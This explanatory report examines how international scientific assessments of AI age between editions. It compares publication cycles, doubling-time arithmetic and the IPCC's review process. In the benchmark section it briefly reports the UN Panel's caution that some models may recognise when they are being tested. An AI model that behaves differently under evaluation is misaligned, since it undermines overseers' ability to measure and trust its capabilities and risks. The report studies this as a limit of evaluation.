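# Continuous and Periodic Scientific Assessment of AI Capabilities and Risks

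## What is a scientific assessment of AI, and when can it be issued?

A scientific assessment is an expert body's judgement, written for decision-makers, of what existing research shows on a question. The experts weigh published studies against one another and report where researchers agree, where they disagree and what nobody has studied yet. They normally run no experiments of their own. Governments have relied on such bodies for decades, most visibly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research.

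Scientific assessment of AI dates from 2023 and has two main international forms. The International AI Safety Report is a series that governments initiated at a summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, which covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, is a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 to report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI.

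AI keeps changing after an assessment of it is published. An assessment body can publish on a fixed cycle, revise its findings as evidence arrives, or combine the two, and each approach involves trade-offs.

### What an assessment adds

A single study answers one question about one group of people at one time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) compares two findings on jobs. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had seen relative employment declines of roughly 15%, while Danish data showed effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The Panel took the two findings together as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Neither research team could have drawn that conclusion from its own data. It is a claim about the whole body of evidence, though it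 is open to challenge because studies from two countries can differ in method as well as in labour market.

A benchmark is a standardised test of what a model can do, and its score has to be interpreted. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel cautions against taking such scores at face value because models may have memorised the answers in training, many tests have become too easy to distinguish between very good models, and some models may recognise that they are being tested. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the resulting problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

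Companies also publish system cards, which accompany new models and describe the tests and safeguards applied to them. According to the Panel, the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluation methods themselves, and government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. An assessment body can compare several companies' cards and point out what they omit, but it can't evaluate tests it hasn't seen, so its assessment still depends partly on which tests companies choose to run and disclose.

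A regulator must reach a decision when it applies a legal standard to a particular product or firm, whereas an assessment body may report that experts disagree without resolving the disagreement. The United Nations states in its published FAQ on the Panel that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

The usual phrase for this restraint is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to the IPCC and suggests that an AI body might adopt it. The General Assembly put nearly the same words into the UN Panel's mandate. The phrase means that experts address questions governments face and describe the likely consequences of each option, but leave the choice to others. The Panel's treatment of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is an example.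 Users of such a model can keep sensitive data on their own systems, and the producer cannot revoke their access, but the producer also has almost no means of preventing misuse. Whether a country should encourage or restrict these models depends on how it values independence from foreign suppliers against the risk of misuse, which research cannot settle.

It is hard to keep a scientific assessment free of policy recommendations. In the same report, the Panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" to serve the languages and cultures that AI now leaves out, and that a Global Fund on AI, an idea from the UN Secretary-General, "may help". Both are mild recommendations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues commit to making no specific policy recommendations.

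### Permanence, timing and text

Discussions of "continuous" assessment tend to conflate three largely independent choices: whether the assessing body continues to exist between publications, whether it publishes on a set date or in response to an event, and whether new text replaces the old text or is added to it.

The UN Panel is a standing body, which the UN contrasts with the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023 and that finished its work in 2024. However, the Panel's main product is an annual report, which it presents at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that effectively sets the deadline. The same text can therefore remain in force for twelve months. The Panel itself may not be permanent. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually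 known as resolution 79/325, member states gave Panel members three-year terms and kept the option of deciding at the Assembly's 82nd session, in 2027, whether the Panel should continue.

The Panel publishes a scheduled report each year. Under the same mandate and with the same members, it may also respond to events by issuing thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single issue, whenever it thinks them necessary.

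A scheduled assessment can respond to an event by adding new text and keeping the old. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition of its series, did this after its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3, which clearly outperformed every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio kept the existing chapters, placed a Chair's note in front of them, marked the affected findings with a dagger that pointed to the note, and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

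*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is an example of updating by replacement. It is a research agenda, a list of what scientists should study next, and its contributors describe it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. It came out of a conference in May 2026. Without needing a standing panel, its contributors rewrote the main text of the 2025 edition, for instance by promoting society's resilience to AI failures to a fourth main heading. Readers therefore have one current text, with no separate update note to reconcile with it.

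When a new edition replaces an old one, though, some topics can be lost. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al.) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the first edition had covered. Readers looking for the series' coverage of copyright still need the first edition. The Panel promises that its preliminary report "will be updated progressively throughout the year", which could mean revising the text or only publishing more briefs alongside it.

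These choices can be combined in any way. A body could also conduct a rolling review, in which it revises a single text whenever new evidence meets a stated criterion. Living systematic reviews in medicine are similar.

### Cut-off, lag and trigger

The evidence cut-off is the date after which the writers consider no new studies. The publication lag is the time from that date to publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues drew on evidence from before December 2025 and published in February 2026, a lag of about two months. The lag can be shorter. The UN Panel released its report on 1 July 2026 and cited a data page from the research group Epoch AI dated 28 May, less than five weeks earlier.

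Neither figure gives the true age of the evidence. Studies that appeared in November 2025 had often tested models that were already several months old, and the evidence in a report keeps getting older after publication. By October 2026, the newest study behind the February report was at least ten months old.

An interim update is a shorter publication between full reports, such as the Key Updates of the International AI Safety Report. It differs from an interim report, which comes before the first full edition. Bengio (2024) published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in May 2024 and invited feedback for the final version.

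A trigger is a rule or event that starts a new assessment, or a revision, outside the normal schedule. The o3 results triggered a note, although no rule written beforehand called for one. The UN Panel also uses its judgement to decide when to write thematic briefs, since the General Assembly named no event that requires one. A rule could instead require the chapter on cyberattacks to be revised whenever an independent tester confirms that a model has a specified capability.

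### The evidence dilemma

Timing matters so much for AI because of what Bengio, in the 2025 report, called an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities sometimes advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to weigh the benefits and risks of an imminent advance before much evidence exists. Acting early may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for the risk or too late to mitigate it.

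Bengio, Clare and colleagues restated the dilemma a year later with a somewhat different emphasis. They give equal stress to how fast AI systems improve and how long it takes to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. They also describe a greater risk in acting early, which they say may entrench interventions that don't work or even do harm. The UN Panel defines the dilemma more one-sidedly, warning that it might be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists but not mentioning the harm of deciding too soon. A government that read only the Panel's definition would see a stronger case for acting quickly than the two editions of the International AI Safety Report provide.

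Several steps separate a new AI capability from a policy. A company builds a model, researchers get access to it, study it and publish, an assessment body weighs their findings, and a government responds. A better publication schedule shortens only the assessment body's step. Bengio's note on o3 came out with the report, which is about as fast as an assessment can be, but at that point there was no public information about how the model performed on open-ended, real-world tasks. He could therefore tell policymakers that capabilities had advanced, but not much about what that meant for risk. When good studies already exist but are left out because the report's text has closed, the assessment body is causing the delay, and a quicker design would remove it.

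Another way to ease the dilemma is to decide how to respond before the evidence arrives. Bengio noted in 2025 that companies and governments were developing early-warning systems and risk management frameworks for this purpose. Some trigger specific mitigation measures when there is new evidence of a risk, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Someone must then judge whether the evidence has arrived, and an annual report is poorly suited to this task.

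### From an "IPCC for AI" to two bodies

By mid-2023, several people had proposed an intergovernmental body that would do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, developed the idea as a "Commission on Frontier AI". It would bring experts together to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and build consensus on them. They cited as precedents the IPCC, the equivalent body for biodiversity, and the panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol.

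They acknowledged the weaknesses. By their count, a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, while there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Having less research also makes it harder for experts to resist governments that want a particular answer. Including many countries would help a commission's legitimacy but might make agreement harder. They concluded that the pace of AI might call for something nimbler, with less institutional structure and less political authority.

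The first body to appear was closer to that nimbler kind. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN backed an international scientific report, and the British government commissioned Bengio to lead it. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes the IPCC as its inspiration. Governments nominated an advisory panel, but the writers kept full control of the content. The interim report came out six months after the summit.

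The UN process took longer. The High-Level Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel in its final report in 2024, and in September of that year member states committed to one in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance. They then negotiated the panel's terms until 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026.

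The Panel published its first report 21 months after the Compact, whereas the Bletchley process took six months to produce its first. Most of the 21 months went into founding the Panel. Its members first met on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published the report four months later, just before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. They labelled it preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) announced the first comprehensive report for 2027.

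## How fast does an assessment of AI go out of date?

We can use the UN Panel's schedule and the pace of AI progress to estimate how far AI will advance before the Panel's next report.

### The arithmetic of ageing

Let L be the publication lag and T the interval between reports, both in months. The evidence is L months old on publication day and L + T months old just before the next report comes out. For someone who opens the report at a random moment between reports, the evidence is L + T/2 months old on average.

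If a measure of AI doubles every D months, it doubles (L+T)/D times in the L + T months between the evidence cut-off and the end of the interval, so it grows by a factor of 2^((L+T)/D).

The evidence in an annual report with a three-month lag is three months old at publication and 15 months old when the next report is due, with an average age of nine months. If D is 4 months, the measure doubles 3.75 times in 15 months and ends up about 13 times as high as at the cut-off. If D is 7 months, it ends up about 4.4 times as high. The evidence in a quarterly update with a one-month lag is never more than four months old, so the factors fall to 2 when D is 4 months and about 1.5 when D is 7.

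| Schedule | Greatest age of the evidence | Growth if D = 4 | Growth if D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, 3-month lag | 15 months | 13 | 4.4 |
| Annual, 1-month lag | 13 months | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| Six-monthly, 3-month lag | 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Quarterly, 3-month lag | 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Quarterly, 1-month lag | 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |

Publishing an annual report more often helps more than editing it faster. In the four-month case, cutting the lag from three months to one reduces the factor to 9.5, while publishing twice a year with a three-month lag reduces it to 4.8. Faster editing matters much more in a quarterly series with a three-month lag, because the lag is half of the greatest age.

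These figures somewhat understate how out of date the assessments become, because they leave out the age of the models that the newest studies tested. If those models were three months old at the cut-off, the annual report's evidence would reach an age of 18 months, and the factor in the four-month case would be about 23.

### How quickly AI capabilities double

Most estimates of D come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the tasks are mostly in software. It doesn't measure how long the model itself can keep working.

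METR (2026) reported in January that in its original data, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the larger set of tasks METR introduced that month, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or just over four months. The United Nations report gives a range of four to seven months. The table's two columns therefore roughly match the recent and long-run trends.

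The formula needs only the rate of growth, which is the steadier part of METR's results. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves changed far more.

But D may not stay constant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but considers that number very uncertain.

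If time horizons sped up by the same amount, a doubling time of four months would shrink to about two, and the annual report's factor would rise from 13 to roughly 180. One company's index is not enough evidence to conclude that. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But because D is in the exponent, even a modest error in it changes the factor a great deal.

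### The arithmetic against the record

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, used nearly the same calculation to make a forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra extended the past trend, allowed for some acceleration and forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An assessment can therefore go out of date because the test it cites can't reliably measure newer models, as well as because the result it cites is old.

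The International AI Safety Report's writers have given figures that fit both ends of the range. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote to accompany the first Key Update in 2025, cites a study in which the 50% horizon grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. That is at least a tripling in seven months, close to what a four-month doubling time predicts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That is at least a tripling in twelve months, which fits a seven-month doubling time better. The figures are rounded and the second uses a stricter standard of success, so they don't contradict each other, but a government would plan differently depending on which one it had read.

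Percentage scores cannot follow the formula for long because they cannot exceed 100%. If the UN Panel's starting figure of 8% on Humanity's Last Exam had doubled every four months, it would have reached 128% after 16 months. The growth rate also depends on the starting score. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that over roughly the first nine months of 2025, the leading score on the same exam rose about fivefold, from 5% to 25%. Over the same period, the leading score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose only from about 75% to 85%.

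FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, is more useful for judging whether a written finding stays true. The best score rose from about 10% to about 25% over the same months of 2025. A January 2025 report that gave the score as 10% was wrong by the autumn, but the statement that models failed most of the problems was still true. That statement later became false even on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The best score there was about 5% in July 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the problem set, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* If an annual report's evidence is two months old at publication, readers rely on it for the same 14 months before the next report replaces it.

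Models do less well on work inside companies, which is a harder test than a benchmark. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research assignments. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

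In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a different conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, which a computer can mark, over the messier ones that fill a working day. Both readings may be right, because task length can grow faster at a low standard of reliability than at a high one. An assessment body's statements about what agents can sometimes do will therefore probably go out of date faster than its statements about what an employer can leave them to do.

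METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update.

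### When growth changes a finding

Policymakers need to know whether a conclusion still holds, but the growth factor only measures how much a number has changed. Many conclusions depend on a threshold. If a measure is at m and the conclusion fails once the measure reaches M, the conclusion holds for D × log₂(M/m) months, where D is the measure's doubling time in months.

Suppose a report estimates the horizon at five hours and concludes that agents cannot yet complete an eight-hour task, a full working day's work, with a 50% chance of success. If the horizon doubles every four months, that conclusion holds for less than three months, about as long as the report takes to publish. Now suppose a report estimates the horizon at 12 hours and concludes that agents cannot complete a 160-hour task, a working month's work. The horizon must double 3.7 times to reach 160 hours, so this conclusion holds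 for about 15 months at the faster rate and 26 months at the slower rate, long enough for an annual cycle.

Some findings have no such threshold. For example, researchers lack good data on how common AI-enabled fraud is, and that finding will hold until they have better data, even if AI systems score higher on software tests.

### How long medical reviews stay current

Medical researchers have measured how long assessments in their field stay current. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) studied 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005 and based on randomised or quasi-randomised trials. They searched for later evidence important enough to warrant an update and used survival analysis to measure how long each review lasted before that evidence appeared.

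They accepted two kinds of signal. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in effect size, for a main outcome or for mortality. A qualitative signal was a difference that would affect clinical decisions, such as new information about harm. They looked for qualitative signals by comparing the wording of each review with that of newer reviews, clinical guidelines, textbooks and pivotal trials, according to the criteria in Shojania (2007).

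The median review went 5.5 years without a signal that it needed updating. Within two years of publication, 23% of reviews had a signal, and 15% had one within a year. Another way to put the low end is that 7% were already out of date when published. Signals appeared for cardiovascular reviews at 2.7 times the rate for other reviews. The researchers judged the need for an update without consulting specialists in each subject, so they may have misjudged some cases.

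The lag is longer in medicine than in AI assessment. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between the last search and publication for 300 reviews indexed between 2009 and 2011. That delay is tolerable for a review that stays current for five years. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* estimates that reviews may stay current for a median of just under three years in fields where researchers publish heavily.

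A measure that doubles every four months grows by half in about ten weeks, so by the 50% criterion alone, an AI report with a three-month lag would be out of date when published. But the comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a drug's effect is fairly stable and new trials mostly improve the estimate of it, whereas a new AI model changes the thing being assessed. The original figure may still be accurate for the older model.

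Updates to medical reviews also suggest that new evidence often leaves conclusions unchanged. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, a network that produces and maintains systematic reviews. By mid-2017, reviewers had updated 204 reviews that pooled results for a main outcome. Only eight of these changed their conclusions, but in 111 the reviewers had found no new trials to add to that analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier studies in which 3% to 9% of updates changed results and conclusions.

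### Which findings age first

Different parts of an AI report go out of date at different rates. The order below is a judgement based on how findings changed between the 2025 and 2026 assessments, and the times are rough estimates.

| Kind of finding | Likely useful life | What makes it age |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels, such as scores and task lengths | A few months | New models |
| Potential for misuse, such as in cyberattacks | Months, with sudden jumps | New models and new tests |
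| Numbers of users | Less than a year | Rapid adoption |
| Safeguards and rules | About a year, or until a company or legislature acts | Dated decisions |
| Effects on jobs and productivity | One to several years | Slow data collection |
| How common harms are | One to several years | Lack of systematic data |
| General properties, such as uneven abilities | Several years | A change in how AI works |

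Findings on misuse are among the fastest to go out of date because they depend on what models can do. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a study in which leading models exploited real software vulnerabilities on the first attempt less than 10% of the time at the start of 2025 and almost 30% by the end. Judgements about biological weapons changed more abruptly that year, when several developers added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help someone build such a weapon.

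User numbers go out of date almost as fast, though the findings based on them may not. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. Five months later, the United Nations report put the number of users of conversational AI, a somewhat different category, at more than a billion. Both reports described adoption as highly uneven between regions.

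Findings on labour markets last longer, partly because firms need time to change how they work and researchers then need time to collect the data. A finding on jobs can therefore go unchallenged for years while describing the effects of models that few people still use. In 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl called the overall effects on employment limited and the evidence on productivity mixed, and in mid-2026 the UN Panel was still weighing American and Danish studies with differing results.

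## What does a fixed reporting cycle gain, and what does it cost?

The IPCC publishes a full assessment of climate research every five to seven years. That interval suits climate because its main quantities change slowly. Global temperature has been rising by roughly 0.2°C per decade, whereas a measure of AI capability that doubles every seven months grows more than a thousandfold in six years. An assessment of AI capabilities therefore needs a shorter cycle than the IPCC's. But the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel both took inspiration from the IPCC, and much of what governments value in IPCC reports comes from the slow steps in producing them.

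### One cycle, step by step

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment ran from October 2015 to July 2023 and produced seven reports. The report on the physical science of climate change shows the whole procedure, and most of the dates and totals below come from its preface.

| Step | Date | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping meeting | May 2017 | Draft outline |
| Government approval of the outline | September 2017 | 13 chapters |
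| Nomination and selection of authors | September 2017 to January 2018 | 234 people from 64 countries |
| Review of the first draft | 2019 | 23,462 comments |
| Review of the second draft | 2020 | 51,387 comments |
| Evidence cut-off | 31 January 2021 | Over 14,000 publications |
| Government comments on the summary | 2021 | 3,158 comments |
| Line-by-line approval | 26 July to 6 August 2021 | Over 186 hours of meetings |
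| Publication | 9 August 2021 | |

Scoping, which settles the questions the report will answer, took place four years before publication in this case. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, who work as volunteers, and the scientists who lead the IPCC choose among the nominees. According to the IPCC, 31 of the 234 authors coordinated the chapters, 167 wrote them and 36 were review editors, who make sure the authors give each substantive comment proper consideration. Another 615 contributing authors supplied material on request.

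Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the final draft of the summary. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the replies.

The report came out just over six months after the evidence cut-off, compared with a median of eight months for medical reviews. Most of the cycle's length therefore comes from the years of drafting before the cut-off and the gap between cycles. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in the Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029* that later assessments can consider any literature that misses a cut-off. But for a physical-science paper published in February 2021, the next full assessment comes about seven years after publication.

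In the last stage, government delegates approve each line of the summary for policymakers only when nobody objects to it, while the authors check that it still agrees with the chapters. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating their wording.

### What the time buys

Review is the most obvious benefit. The second draft drew twice as many comments as the first, so reviewers still found plenty to question after the authors had revised the text. The number of comments doesn't prove that they improved the report, and some authors doubted the value of the first round. In *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023), one author complained that the text changed so much between drafts that many replies to first-round comments became obsolete.

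An outline agreed in advance also keeps subjects in a report when they are not in the news. The outline required coverage of the carbon cycle, the oceans and regional rainfall whether or not anything dramatic had happened there. A body that writes only when something important happens will write mostly about what attracts attention, and its readers may wrongly assume that nothing has changed elsewhere. A fixed date alone does not guarantee breadth. The second International AI Safety Report came out on schedule but covered fewer subjects than the first.

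Regular editions on the same subject give readers a baseline. *AI-assisted longitudinal comparison of scenario knowledge representation in IPCC synthesis reports* (Warin and Bisson, 2026) traces how the IPCC has treated the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. The idea is nearly absent from the early assessments. In the fifth it is an assumption that depends on the model used, and in the sixth it is a necessary but limited part of reaching net zero. Such comparisons get harder when a new edition changes its structure. Some scientists who wrote the physical-science report told Connors and colleagues that research on past climates had become harder to find because the new outline spread it over several chapters.

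When negotiators know a report's publication date in advance, they can plan around it. Many delegates at the IPCC's 2021 approval session described the report as a key input to that November's climate summit in Glasgow, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021).

Approval also gives governments a stake in the findings. As Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (2026) explains, once governments have adopted a summary, its findings count as a factual basis that all of them recognise. A delegate who disputes a finding in later negotiations is disputing a sentence their own government accepted. A body that published on a fixed date without government approval would not get this benefit.

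### Workload and bargaining

The literature has grown much faster than the IPCC's capacity to read it. Between the Fourth and Sixth Assessments, the number of climate papers in the journals most cited by the physical-science authors grew at least fivefold, and the number of review comments more than doubled. Author teams grew far less, and shrank between the fifth and sixth. When some authors stopped contributing, their colleagues had to take on their work. Connors and colleagues received survey responses from 152 of the 234 authors and editors. They suspect that people who had dropped out were less likely to respond, so the survey may understate the problem.

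Overwork can affect the findings too. Only 18% of respondents said they had done a systematic literature review, which uses a repeatable method to find and select studies. Without one, authors may rely too heavily on papers they already know. An assessment can therefore take four years to draft and review and still be less systematic in its choice of evidence than a much smaller medical review.

The approval session exposes the summary to political pressure. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes a study of how summaries changed after governments commented on them. In a few cases, large chunks of highly political material disappeared, but most summaries became longer and clearer and gained examples. Governments may also influence the text through authors from their own country. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International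 Organization Reports* that shared nationality can bias such reports, and test this using government comments on the Sixth Assessment's summary about cutting emissions.

### Do climate assessments understate the danger?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to underestimate how fast and how severely the climate will change, particularly when they write large assessments. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Critics reinforce this tendency by attacking scientists more for false alarms than for missed dangers.

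Some of the evidence comes from comparing projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006.

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how the tendency might work. In the preceding decade, researchers had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than in the models. The IPCC assumed that ice-sheet flow would stay roughly constant through the century, which left out any future acceleration. It could instead have used the models with caveats, presented several rough estimates, or described its sea-level figure as a probable lower bound. Its range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.18 to 0.59 metres, while individual scientists soon afterwards published estimates as high as two metres. Some of the research behind these higher estimates was already under way but missed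 the deadline. The evidence cut-off and the need for consensus thus both favoured a less alarming figure.

Brysse and colleagues also describe how scientists can be criticized for raising an alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of causing panic. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

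This evidence does not fully support the general claim. Brysse and colleagues drew on only a few comparisons, two of which used largely the same data. IPCC temperature projections had mostly been accurate, and the first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred. The IPCC had also made slightly stronger statements about hurricanes than a later group of experts did. Its 2007 assessment contained a well-known error, greatly exaggerating how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear. The ice-sheet estimate was for 2100, so nobody can yet tell whether it was too low. Even if assessments do understate on average, readers can't tell how much to add to any one figure.

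More recent evidence seems to point the other way. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used large language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and from newspaper coverage. It found that the summaries for policymakers lean towards the more severe end of the technical summaries they are based on, but stay within the accepted scientific ranges. Most of the shift came from emphasising the higher figures in a range, and almost none from choosing worst-case emissions scenarios.

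Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the IPCC, considers this a very significant finding. He notes in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that three language models' scores all showed bias in the same direction, although one model's were consistently lower. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one model, but models trained on similar text could share a bias.

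Both findings can be true, because Brysse and colleagues compared projections with outcomes, whereas Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with their sources. An assessment could project too little sea-level rise in its chapters and then emphasise the top of that range in its summary. The sea-level case is more relevant to AI because it shows how authors can leave a possible acceleration out of a forecast when they have no agreed way to estimate it.

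### A cycle without a date

The IPCC has no rule that fixes the date of its next report. Its 195 member states agree on the dates by consensus in each cycle. This usually takes "a matter of minutes", the French scientist Robert Vautard says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), but the states have been arguing over the dates for the Seventh Assessment since January 2024.

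Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years, and the next review is due at the UN climate summit in November 2028. Vautard and the other scientists in charge of the three main reports proposed finishing all three by September 2028. The European Union, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in time for the review, but India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other countries want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions published in 2029, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026).

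Those who want more time argue that a short schedule overloads reviewers and excludes scientists from poorer countries, who may struggle to publish in time or to take unpaid leave for IPCC work. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, said that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Russia's economy ministry said that tying the assessment to UN negotiations endangers the IPCC's independence.

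Supporters of the 2028 date reply that an assessment is useless if policymakers don't have it when they decide. Without new reports, negotiators would have to rely on the ones from 2021 and 2022, which came out before the first year in which global temperature averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Some participants also suspect oil producers of stalling to avoid pressure for faster emissions cuts.

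The concern about inclusion has some basis, whatever the motives of the governments that raise it. Connors and colleagues counted only about 11 works in languages other than English among the roughly 13,500 cited in the 2021 physical-science report. But an extra year would do little for inclusion unless scientists in poorer countries also got money and staff. The IPCC's own funding is uncertain. The IPCC explains that its trust fund, which pays for scientists from developing countries to take part, depends entirely on voluntary contributions from governments. The United States, its largest funder, left the IPCC in January 2026.

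In October 2026, IPCC delegates in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable and suspended the meeting without a budget for 2027. They resumed online on 1 December and three days later agreed on the budget, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). They also postponed funding for some of the meetings where scientists are to prepare the main reports, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* (2026). Each postponement leaves less time before the 2028 summit, so the countries that prefer 2029 may get that date even if the others never agree to it.

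A fixed cycle is therefore dependable only if the assessment body's members can't renegotiate the deadline. The UN Panel on AI is better protected against this because the General Assembly already requires it to report every year.

### How climate science fills the gap

Governments can ask the IPCC for a special report on one subject. During the Sixth Assessment it published one on global warming of 1.5°C in 2018 and two in 2019, one on land and one on the oceans and ice. Special reports are narrower than full assessments but go through the same review and line-by-line approval, so they aren't fast. Governments requested the 1.5°C report at the Paris summit in December 2015 and received it nearly three years later. The Seventh Assessment includes only one special report, on cities, which governments are due to consider in March 2027.

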